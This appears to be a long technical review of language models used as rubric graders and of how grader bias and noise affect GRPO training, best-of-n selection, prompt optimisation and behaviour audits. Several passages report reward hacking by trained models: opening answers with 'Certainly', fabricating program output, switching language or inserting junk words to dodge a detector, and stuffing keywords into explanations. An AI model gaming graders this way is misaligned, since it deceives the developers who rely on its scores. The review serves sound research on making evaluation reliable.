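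### Length, position, style and the grader's own answers

Other errors follow a pattern. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models used as graders tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own answers. Patterned errors are more worrying than random ones because an optimiser can exploit them, for example by training a model to write longer answers.

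*Does the Citation Matter?* found a weak rank correlation of 0.14 between answer length and score. This is hard to interpret because a longer answer has room to meet more criteria, so even a fair grader would produce some correlation. A cleaner test is to pad an answer with sentences that add nothing, grade it again, and see whether the score rises.

Even when a grader scores one answer at a time, the order of the criteria, or of the options within a criterion, can affect its verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore shuffled the options for each verdict. Shuffling doesn't remove the grader's preference for certain positions, but it stops that preference from always helping the same option.

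A grader may prefer its own answers because they are better, so testing for bias requires comparing its choices with human ones. Such a comparison made GPT-4's high marks for GPT-3.5's news summaries look suspicious. The main results in *ClinConsensus* may reflect the same bias, since GPT-5.1 was the grader and the closely related GPT-5.2 came first. That ranking may be correct, but it would be more convincing if a grader from another company also produced it.

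Style can also affect a score when it has nothing to do with the criterion. A confident tone or a tidy list may make an answer look more complete than it is. The padding test works here too, by comparing the answer's score with the score of a version that makes the same claims in a different style.

### The pull of an earlier score

Software that asks a model to revise its work may include the previous score in the next grading prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how this affects scores. Eight graders repeatedly scored 20 fixed texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5, producing 185,271 valid scores. Some prompts contained only the task, the text and the rubric. Others also presented the text as a revision, with an attempt number and an earlier score.

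Seven of the eight graders gave lower scores when the prompt included an earlier score, even though that score was a random number below the pass mark of 4. A real earlier score would be evidence about the text and might reasonably be given some weight, but these random scores carried no information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's barely changed. The share of texts that Claude passed fell by 22 percentage points.

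Including an earlier score in the prompt sometimes affected the grade more than the size of that score did. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave the text a 5 with a probability of about 93% when the prompt had no earlier score. The probability fell to almost zero when the prompt included one, whether it was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summarisation task, though, GPT-4.1's scores rose and fell with the earlier score. The prompts with an earlier score also included an attempt number, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of indicating that an earlier attempt had failed.

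In the same study, incorrect labels also made GPT-4.1 less accurate in a company's system for checking whether messaging campaigns followed the rules. An earlier program had mislabeled all 222 campaigns in one group. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when the prompt left out the old label and 11.3% when the prompt included it. In a second group of 219, adding a wrong label to the prompt cut its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

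Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier result removed the average loss of accuracy in that second group. The same warning did not reduce the drop in its scores on the summarisation task, and asking it to reason step by step made that drop larger. The dependable remedy is to leave old scores out of the prompt. If a later step needs them, software can store them where the grader has no access to them.

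### Conventions that the criterion never states

Sometimes a grader follows the written criterion and still disagrees with human raters, because the raters were applying an unwritten rule. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect this happened with a set of essays by learners of English. The human raters put 36.3% of their marks in the top two levels, compared with no more than 4.2% for Jev and the three language models.

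| Grader | Exact match with the human score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.8% |
| Decider, best setting | 51.0% |
| Human raters, compared with one another | 51.4% |

The top level for grammar described the writing as native-like. A grader that applied this literally would almost never award it to a learner, whereas experienced raters may use it for the best essays they usually see. Rao and Callison-Burch came up with this explanation after looking at the errors, so it still needs to be tested separately. It also doesn't explain why the Decider, which was given the same descriptions, did as well as the human raters.

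Some of the disagreement came from how the labels were rounded. Almost half of the essay labels were averages that fell exactly between two levels, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded them up. In one setting, the Decider's scores were on average 0.46 levels lower than those labels, but their average was almost exactly right when compared with labels rounded down.

A grader that is one level too strict on every answer still ranks the answers correctly, so an optimiser can use its scores. But if the grader never uses the top levels, it gives a good essay and an excellent one the same mark, and the scores can't steer the optimiser towards the better one.

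### Rewording a criterion and reversing it

Another way to learn a scale's conventions is to adjust the grader's output. RULERS, a method that Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, developed, does this in three stages:

1. A language model turns the human rubric into a detailed checklist. Software then locks the checklist, so that the grader uses exactly the same version for every answer.
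2. The grader marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the text. Software checks the citations where it can.
3. A statistical model, fitted to 200 human-scored examples, converts the checklist results into a score on the human scale.

The last stage alone might account for the benefit, so Hong and colleagues also applied it to a grader that simply read the rubric and gave a score. The table shows quadratic weighted kappa with GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

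| Material | Simple scoring | Simple scoring, adjusted | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Learners' essays | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Sentences written from data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Adjustment improved grading in every case, and the full RULERS method improved it further, with the largest gains on essays. On summaries, though, simpler methods beat RULERS when a Llama model was the grader. The comparison also slightly favours RULERS, because its statistical model had several results per answer instead of a single score. Dev and colleagues had found that splitting a rubric into parts made grading worse, but they tuned the weights on synthetic answers. RULERS used real human scores, which probably explains much of the difference.

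Hong and colleagues also tested whether superficial changes to the rubric affected GPT-4o-mini's grading. They reversed the order of the criteria in one version and paraphrased them in another. Agreement with people stayed fairly stable under RULERS but tended to shift more under methods that relied more directly on the raw rubric. A developer using one of those methods should therefore expect a harmless edit to the prompt to change some scores.

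A grader must change its verdict when the meaning of a criterion changes. Stability under rewording isn't enough, because a grader that ignored the rubric would also be stable. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a grader responds to changes in meaning, using 1,000 HealthBench conversations. For each conversation, one small model, Mistral-7B, rewrote a criterion to mean the opposite, and another, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, graded the same answer against both versions.

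The verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases when Gemma-7b-it had written the answers and 32.2% when Llama-3.1-8B had. These figures overstate the problem, because in most of the other cases the grader marked both versions of the criterion as "not met", which can be fair. For example, an answer that never mentions the kidneys fails both "states that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys" and "states that ibuprofen is safe for the kidneys". The grader marked both versions as met, which is much harder to defend, in 0.8% and 3.1% of cases respectively.

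In a second, more damaging experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write one answer that met it and one that didn't. The table shows how the same Qwen grader judged 493 such pairs.

| Verdicts | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Credited only the answer meant to meet the criterion | 37.7% |
| Credited both | 21.7% |
| Credited neither | 22.7% |
| Credited only the answer meant to fail | 17.8% |

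Adding the first two rows gives a sensitivity of about 0.59. The grader also credited about 40% of the answers meant to fail, so its specificity is about 0.60. Tossing a coin would give 0.50 for both. Mistral-7B may not always have written what the researchers asked for, although they inspected the pairs. The grader is also a small model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the best current ones. But developers do use graders of this size, because training needs so many verdicts, and they should test them this way first.

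Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the grader's verdict from the criterion alone, without the answer. Its balanced accuracy was 80–88%, where guessing gives 50%. They regard this as a warning that a rubric's wording influences the verdict, but it may only show that some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most answers will give some general advice and few will state an exact dose, so even a perfect grader's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criterion.

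### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, a simple formula can correct its average. Let $t$ be the true share of criteria met. The grader's observed share is made up of the met criteria that it credits and the unmet criteria that it credits by mistake:

$$\text{observed} = t \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - t)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

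Solving for $t$ gives the correction:

$$t = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 and marks 62% of criteria as met. The true share of criteria met is (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60.

*Does the Citation Matter?* applies the formula to HallOumi, a small model that judged whether the sources cited in Google's health summaries supported the statements. HallOumi labelled 47.1% of the statements as supported. People checked 100 statements, and HallOumi had correctly labelled 51 of the 67 supported ones and 30 of the 33 unsupported ones. Its sensitivity was therefore 0.761 and its specificity 0.909, and with these values the formula corrects the share of supported statements to 56.7%.

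The correction widens the 95% confidence interval from 46.1–48.2% to 45.3–68.6%, because 100 checked statements leave the error rates themselves uncertain. A weaker grader makes the corrected share more uncertain. With the sensitivity and specificity of the Qwen grader above, the denominator of the correction formula is only about 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes an error of about five points in the corrected share.

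The formula also corrects only the average. It doesn't show which verdicts were wrong, so it can't correct the reward for any single answer. A developer can use it to report progress more accurately, but the optimiser still uses the uncorrected verdicts.

The error rates also have to describe the answers that the grader is scoring now. Suppose the earlier grader, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, is used in training, and the model learns to write vague sentences that sound as if they meet a criterion. The grader's specificity falls to 0.60. If the true share of met criteria is still 0.60, the grader will now mark a share of 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.70 as met. The old correction turns this into (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.71. The corrected figure has risen by 11 percentage points, although the answers meet no more criteria than before. To use the correction during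 training, a developer must measure the error rates again on a fresh sample of the current model's answers, graded by people.

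## How scores drive training and search

The optimiser receives the scores with no indication of which verdicts were wrong, so the harm an error does depends on how the optimiser uses the scores. A training algorithm uses all of them to adjust the model, while a search may keep only the highest.

### From verdicts to a training update

The ibuprofen rubric gives 5, 3 and 2 points for three good features of an answer, and a penalty of 5 for a false safety claim. Under the formula that Mahmoud and colleagues use, the reward is the sum of the points earned and the penalties avoided, divided by 15, the total of the weights' absolute values. Suppose the model writes two more answers. Answer C gives the warning, the advice and an alternative, and says nothing false. Answer D only thanks the patient for the question.

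| | Earned | Avoided | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 7 | 5 | 12/15 = 0.80 |
| Answer B | 10 | 0 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| Answer C | 10 | 5 | 15/15 = 1.00 |
| Answer D | 0 | 5 | 5/15 = 0.33 |

Gunjal and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues both used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to turn such rewards into changes to the model's weights. GRPO grades on a curve, comparing each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of imperfect graders, give the rule as

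$$A_i = \frac{R_i - m}{d + \epsilon}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage, $m$ and $d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The four rewards above have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.243. The table shows their advantages, and what happens if the grader misses the false claim in answer B.

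| | Reward | Advantage | Reward if the grader misses the claim | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.80 | +0.41 | 0.80 | +0.06 |
| Answer B | 0.67 | −0.14 | 1.00 | +0.80 |
| Answer C | 1.00 | +1.24 | 1.00 | +0.80 |
| Answer D | 0.33 | −1.51 | 0.33 | −1.65 |

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write the basic update as

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

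The gradient term, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, is the direction to move the weights to make answer $y_i$ more probable. $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The update therefore raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers it for those with negative ones. Full versions of the algorithm also limit how much one step can change an answer's probability, and many add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

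One missed claim changes every answer's advantage, even though the grader judged the other three answers correctly. The advantage of answer A, the safe but incomplete reply, falls nearly to zero, and C's falls by about a third.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Suppose an answer contains a false claim next to an accurate warning. If the grader misses the false claim and scores the answer above average, training makes both the claim and the warning more probable. It takes many updates to separate the two. The warning also appears in answers without the claim, so its probability will tend to rise overall, while the claim's probability rises only if answers containing it keep scoring above average.

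Dividing by the positive points alone gives the four answers rewards of 0.7, 0.5, 1.0 and 0. GRPO computes the same advantages from these rewards as from the earlier ones, because the two formulas differ only by a constant and a scale factor. The 0.33 that D gets for saying nothing therefore does no harm here.

But dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences. If three answers score 0.80 and the fourth scores 0.81, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73, more than C got for being clearly the best. That hundredth of a point could easily be noise from the grader. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out this division.

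### Rewards from comparisons

GRPO compares rewards only within a group, so the win rates from pairwise grading can serve as rewards. If the grader ranks the four answers C, A, B, D, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These win rates don't reflect how much better one answer is than another, so A is now as far ahead of B as C is ahead of A, however serious B's false claim is.

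Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average win rate in a group is always one half, even if the answers improve. A developer who trains this way therefore needs a separate measure of progress.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested training on win rates for short fiction, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the grader. Their method introduces the rubric's criteria one at a time. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 73.9% of the time when training used win rates, and 55.7% when it used absolute scores.

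The gap was much smaller on HealthBench, where training on win rates raised the score by 14.6% and training on absolute scores raised it by 13.4%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria, such as listing a treatment's side effects, are easier to judge one answer at a time than whether a story has a clear plot. The fiction test also used comparisons, which may have favoured the model trained on them. On a second writing benchmark, GPT-5.2 scored the two versions with a rubric and gave them nearly equal scores of 50.1 and 49.8.

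Comparisons are probably worth making only when a criterion is hard to score on its own. Comparing every pair of 8 answers on 13 criteria takes at least 364 comparisons per prompt. Motwani and colleagues propose a tournament that pairs answers with similar records, as in chess tournaments. The number of comparisons would then grow roughly in proportion to the number of answers instead of its square.

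### Weighted sums and gates

Under the weighted sum, the optimiser discourages D, which is useless but harmless, far more than B, which could injure someone. A gate that sets the reward to 0 for any false safety claim reverses this. The table shows the advantages under the sum and the gate, and how they change when the grader applies the gate wrongly.

| | Weighted sum | Gate | Gate, but the grader misses B's claim | Gate, but the grader wrongly fails C |
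|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | +0.41 | +0.68 | +0.06 | +1.58 |
| Answer B | −0.14 | −1.36 | +0.80 | −0.86 |
| Answer C | +1.24 | +1.19 | +0.80 | −0.86 |
| Answer D | −1.51 | −0.51 | −1.65 | +0.15 |

The gate works well when the grader is right, but it makes the grader's mistakes more harmful. If the grader misses B's claim, B's advantage changes by 2.16, compared with 0.93 under the weighted sum. The error in the last column is worse. A single false alarm pushes the best answer down as hard as the dangerous one and pushes the empty reply up slightly. Under the weighted sum, the same false alarm would leave C with an advantage of +0.29.

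OpenAI's service lets developers combine several scores with a formula. For example, they can build a gate by multiplying the total by a score that is either 1 or 0, so an answer that fails it gets 0 overall. They can also use the lowest score as the overall score.

A large penalty is a useful compromise. If the penalty for a false claim exceeds the total positive points (10 here), any answer with the claim scores below an empty reply. With a penalty of 12, B gets 10/22 = 0.45 and D gets 12/22 = 0.55. Unlike a gate, a large penalty still distinguishes between two answers that both contain the claim, so the optimiser can learn from a group in which every answer is flawed.

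### When all the answers score alike

If every answer in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. This happens when a prompt is so hard that all the answers fail or so easy that they all pass. According to Gupta and Joshi, it is common even when the grader makes no mistakes. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out such groups.

A rubric with many criteria produces fewer ties than a pass/fail verdict, but this advantage gradually shrinks during training. *Rubric-based Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, an informal review by colored-dye, points out that criteria that were difficult at first become trivial as the model improves. The DR Tulu project dealt with this by updating the rubric during training to keep criteria on which the model's answers still differed.

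Answers with the same score can differ in quality. If every answer to the ibuprofen question earns full marks, some may be clearer than others or contain errors that the rubric doesn't mention. The scores contain no information about those differences, so the model stops improving on that prompt.

### Random errors

A grader's error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is actually good, and systematic if its probability also depends on something else about the question or answer, such as a particular phrase. A model can learn to write a phrase that causes a systematic error, but it cannot cause a random one.

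Rad and colleagues worked out what random errors do to GRPO when the grader gives a pass or a fail. A good answer passes with a probability equal to the grader's sensitivity, and a bad one passes with a probability of 1 minus its specificity. The difference between the two is

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

which is also the denominator of the formula that corrects a grader's average score. If $p$ is the probability that the model writes a bad answer, it changes over time according to

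$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive or zero, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction. If $J$ is above 0, bad answers become rarer until they disappear, and errors merely slow this down. At 0, the model drifts without improving. Below 0, bad answers take over.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small model to write Python programs while adding artificial errors to the rewards. The model's accuracy on new problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when $J$ was negative. In theory, a grader that is only somewhat better than chance could therefore train a model as well as a perfect grader, given enough time.

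The result depends on several conditions:

- The errors are random, and each reward is a simple pass or fail.
- The model already writes a good answer occasionally, since GRPO can only strengthen what the model produces.
- Training continues for as long as necessary, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model.
- The equation describes average behaviour, so a single run may differ.

Real training runs end after a limited time, so a grader's errors can lower the final score. In an experiment by Rad and colleagues, included in Gupta and Joshi's survey, training with a perfect grader led to a score of 20.8. With $J$ at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most of the grader's errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances. With a drift penalty, the model settles at a level of accuracy that depends on $J$, so training for longer may not close the gap with a perfect grader.

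Models also differ in how well they tolerate incorrect rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards for some of the questions in a mathematics data set. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although the theory predicted slow improvement at that level, where $J$ was 0.4.

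Researchers can also use known error rates to correct the updates themselves, as Cai and colleagues proposed in 2025. Gupta and Joshi report that this correction helps when the errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. It failed, even with the true error rates, when the errors came from wrong reference answers that matched the model's own mistakes.

With a rubric, random grading errors can make training favour the worse answer, a complication that the single-verdict theory leaves out. Suppose the grader misses B's false claim half the time, at random, and judges everything else correctly. B's reward is then 0.67 when the grader catches the claim and 1.00 when it doesn't, an average of 0.83, while A always gets 0.80. B's average advantage is +0.33 and A's is +0.24, so training favours B, the dangerous answer.

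The error was random, and $J$ for that criterion was a respectable 0.5. In effect, each criterion's weight is multiplied by its $J$, so the penalty of 5 was worth only 2.5. Random errors can therefore change the direction of training as well as slow it, if the grader is less reliable on some criteria than on others. A developer should measure accuracy separately for the criteria that matter most, because a good average could hide low accuracy on one of them.

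### Systematic errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied systematic errors by planting them in an otherwise perfect grader. They trained two small models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. In some runs, they altered the program so that it also accepted any answer containing a certain word.

When that word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with it and mostly kept doing the arithmetic correctly. Soon nearly every answer passed, and the model stopped improving because the scores no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When the word was "python", the model began to write code and make up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect grader.

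Egashira and colleagues explain the difference using the conditional advantage of a word or phrase, which is the average advantage that a perfect grader would give to the answers containing it. If it is positive, those answers tend to be better than the rest of their group. When they repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases, the outcome depended mainly on the phrase's conditional advantage and on how common the phrase was before training.

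| | Answers with the phrase are better than average | Answers with the phrase are worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase is common at the start | The model stops improving too early | The model gets worse |
| Phrase is rare at the start | The phrase spreads, then the model stops improving | The phrase dies out and does little harm |

Suppose a grader wrongly accepts "ask your pharmacist what to take" as naming an alternative painkiller. Models often write that sentence, and replies containing it are probably sensible. A model trained on the grader's scores will probably keep giving cautious, decent advice but never learn to mention paracetamol. A grader that gives credit for a confident tone is more dangerous if confident replies are more often wrong.

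The overall error rate is a poor guide to these outcomes. In another experiment, the program accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, above or below, and the model improved for a while and then stopped. Egashira and colleagues then had the program accept such answers on one side only. The program made fewer errors, but the trained model did worse. They suggest that the one-sided version taught the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

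Wrongly rejecting good answers did less damage, because a model can often find a way around the rule. When the program rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive words that confused the language-detection software. Both still learned the arithmetic, but more slowly. But if a grader rejects every answer on some subject, the model has no way around the rule and learns nothing about that subject.

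These were small models on a simple task, and a real grader has many overlapping faults. Still, the results give good reason to worry more about over-crediting than strictness. Many inexpensive graders over-credit. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate graders' verdicts with the majority verdict of their reference panel. GPT-4o-mini over-credited 19.8% of science criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%. Qwen3-30B-A3B over-credited 37.1% of medical criteria and wrongly rejected 1.0%.

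### Choosing the best of several answers

In best-of-$n$ selection, the model writes $n$ answers, the grader scores them, and software returns the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model's weights, but the grader's errors still affect which answer is returned, because an answer is more likely to be selected if its score is too high.

Suppose answer quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the grader adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+s^2}$. According to a table from the University of Washington, the largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is on average 1.77 above the mean, so the highest of 16 scores is on average $1.77\sqrt{1+s^2}$ above the mean score.

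*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows how to split that lead. Quality accounts for the same share of the lead as of the total variance, $1/(1+s^2)$, so the winner's real quality is $1.77/\sqrt{1+s^2}$ above average.

| Standard deviation of the grader's error | Winner's score above average | Part that is quality | Part that is error |
|---|---|---|---|
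| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

The worst grader produces the highest winning score and the worst winner, so a developer who chose between graders by their winning scores would pick the worst grader.

Improving the grader also helps more than adding answers. With a grader error of 2, going from 16 answers to 32 raises the winner's quality from 0.79 to 0.93. Keeping 16 answers and halving the error instead raises it to 1.25.

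#### When more answers make things worse

In this example, more answers always help at least a little. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this depends on how often the grader makes very large errors. The paper assumes that quality has an upper limit and that the grader's errors are independent of quality.

With normally distributed scoring errors, the highest-scoring of $n$ answers keeps getting better as $n$ grows. If large errors are somewhat more common, the improvement levels off. If very large errors are common enough (a heavy tail), the winner gets better at first and then worse, until it is no better than a random answer. This happens because, when $n$ is large, the top score is almost certainly due to an enormous error rather than the answer's quality.

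If the grader's errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones, the top score tends to go to a bad answer, and best-of-n can do worse than picking at random, even when the errors are normally distributed.

Ordinary accuracy figures can hide this because they average over all the answers. With 64 answers, the highest-scoring one falls in the top 1% of scores about 47% of the time, since $1 - 0.99^{64} = 0.47$. A grader could be excellent on the other 99% and still select poor answers.

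Such failures seem to be uncommon in practice. Gui and colleagues checked 65 combinations of task and reward model on public data and found failures only in code generation. They produced another by hiding the question from a reward model scoring mathematics answers. Accuracy then peaked at $n = 4$ answers and was about 6 percentage points lower at $n = 256$. They studied reward models rather than prompted graders, but a developer using either can label a sample of answers, plot accuracy against $n$, and choose the $n$ where the curve levels off.

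#### When many answers pass

A pass/fail grader, or a rubric on which many answers get full marks, leaves several winners. If software picks one of them at random, the probability of returning a good answer is

$$S_n = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right)$$

as Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows. In this formula, $s$ is the probability that an answer passes and $a$ is the probability that it is good and passes. The ratio $a/s$ is the grader's precision, and no number of answers can raise $S_n$ above it.

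Suppose 30% of a model's answers are good, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. Then $a$ is 0.27, $s$ is 0.41, and the ceiling is 66%.

| Number of answers | At least one is good | Software returns a good one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% |
| 4 | 76% | 58% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 66% |

Real questions also differ in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. With ten attempts at each problem, it solved 61% of them at least once, rather than the 96% expected if all were equally hard, because it almost never solved about a third of them.

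Adding graders to a majority vote may not raise the ceiling. On one mathematics benchmark, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight graders, so a majority vote would have accepted them too. Iyengar proves that extra votes lower the ceiling whenever they increase acceptances of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptances of right answers. This happened on the mathematics benchmark but not on a set of difficult science questions.

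#### How selection differs from training

Best-of-n can only return answers that the unchanged model could write. If the model writes a certain misleading answer once in 10,000 attempts, that answer will appear among 16 attempts at most 0.16% of the time. Training does not have this limit because it changes the model. A run with 20,000 prompts and 16 answers each would produce that answer about 32 times, and if the grader gave it a high score every time, each appearance would make the next one more probable.

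Gao and colleagues measured how far best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning each move a model's output from where it started, using a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The distance grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$ for best-of-$n$, and roughly with the square of the number of steps for reinforcement learning without a drift penalty. Best-of-$n$ is therefore safer when the grader's faults are unknown, but it must generate and score $n$ answers to every question.

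### Optimising a prompt

A search can also change the model's prompt. Software tries a prompt on a set of tasks, a grader scores the answers, and another model proposes a better prompt. The model then uses the highest-scoring prompt for every future answer, so the search does not have to be repeated for each one.

*GEPA* (2025) describes a method that learns from written feedback as well as scores. A language model reads records of earlier attempts, along with comments on them, and uses them to rewrite the prompt. The grader's explanation might show that an answer named no alternative painkiller, which a score of 0.80 alone would not, and the next prompt could then include an instruction to name one.

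A search that keeps only the prompt with the best average can get stuck, since every new prompt would be a variation on the same idea. *GEPA* therefore keeps the prompts that do best on individual tasks and picks one at random when it needs a prompt to rewrite. A prompt that is mediocre overall but handles kidney patients unusually well would be kept, and its useful instruction could be carried into later versions.

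The grader's mistakes can end up in the prompt too. If the grader gives credit whenever an answer mentions a topic, a prompt that tells the model to mention every possible topic will score well. A developer can notice and delete such an instruction because it is in plain language, whereas the same behavior is much harder to find in a model's weights. Written feedback also gives the search more detail about what the grader rewards, so it is sensible to read the final prompt before using it.

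### Searching for unwanted behaviour

Auditing tools such as Petri and Bloom use a grader to look for bad behaviour instead of good answers. One language model sets up situations and sends messages to the model under test, and a grader scores the conversations for the behaviour the developer described. An auditor can then explore variations on the highest-scoring conversations. This search changes the tested model's inputs but not its weights.

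The boundaries of the definition decide what the audit counts. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model gives false reassurance about medicines. The definition has to settle several cases:

- The model leaves out a risk but doesn't deny it.
- A character in a story gives the reassurance.
- The model repeats a patient's false belief in order to correct it.
- The model gives the reassurance, then withdraws it in the next message.

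If the definition of false reassurance includes fiction, the search may produce mostly stories, because a model will write a careless doctor into a story more readily than it will mislead a patient. The audit could then show a high rate of false reassurance without any case that resembles a real consultation. A definition that counted only outright denials of risk would miss a model that reliably fails to mention the risk.

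When a behaviour is rare, false alarms can also outnumber real cases. Suppose 1% of 10,000 conversations contain the behaviour, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. It will flag 90 of the 100 real cases and 495 of the 9,900 others, so about 15% of the flagged conversations are real. A search that builds on those results will mostly explore situations that confuse the grader. People should read the highest-scoring conversations before the search continues from them.

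An audit that searches in this way can show that a behaviour is possible and what brings it out. Because the search chose situations for their high scores, its results cannot be used to estimate how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. For that, a developer needs a separate sample of ordinary conversations, scored with the same definition.

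## What training does when the grader makes mistakes

A grader's score for an answer mixes the answer's quality with two kinds of error. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a sum:

$$J = Q + B + \varepsilon$$

Here $Q$ is true quality, $B$ is bias (systematic error), and $\varepsilon$ is noise (random error). Assume for now that the grading definition has no faults, so a perfect reader who applied it would give each answer a score of exactly $Q$.

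Random errors in the grader's scores mostly cancel out over thousands of updates, but bias doesn't, because the grader gives the same bonus to a feature such as a confident tone every time. Points from bias count as much as points from quality, so training moves the model towards whichever are easiest to gain.

Training can push a model more strongly towards a common feature that the grader wrongly rewards than towards a rare feature that earns a larger reward. Suppose a feature adds $b$ to the reward and appears in a share $p$ of the model's answers. If training can only make the feature more or less common, its push towards the feature is proportional to $b\,p(1-p)$. For example, suppose naming paracetamol adds 0.3 to the reward for the ibuprofen question, but the model does so in only 1 in 1,000 answers. The grader's bias adds 0.1 for a reassuring last sentence, which appears in 30% of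 answers. The push towards paracetamol is then proportional to 0.3 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.0003, and the push towards the reassuring sentence to 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.021, which is about 70 times as strong.

A reassuring sentence can also earn its bonus on every medical question, while naming paracetamol helps with only a few. Updates from thousands of prompts therefore all push the model towards including the sentence. To gain as much by giving better answers, the model would have to learn something different for almost every question.

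The same thing happens when software optimises a prompt instead of a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a grader that checked the reasons a model gave for its decisions and put too much weight on certain keywords. The optimiser rewrote the model's prompt so that every explanation began with a stock passage full of those keywords. The score rose, although the passage added no meaning.

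### Earlier evidence from reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using reward models instead of prompted graders. They used a large reward model in place of people to choose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimised against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score peaked and then fell.

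For best-of-$n$ selection, the large model's score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the distance between the optimised output and the starting model's output. $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the improvement wears off. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, so doubling $d$ from its best value loses the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data on selections from up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

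Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers becoming unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, a reward model could keep rewarding length after the extra words stopped helping. Normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall, because it slows real improvement but never reverses it.

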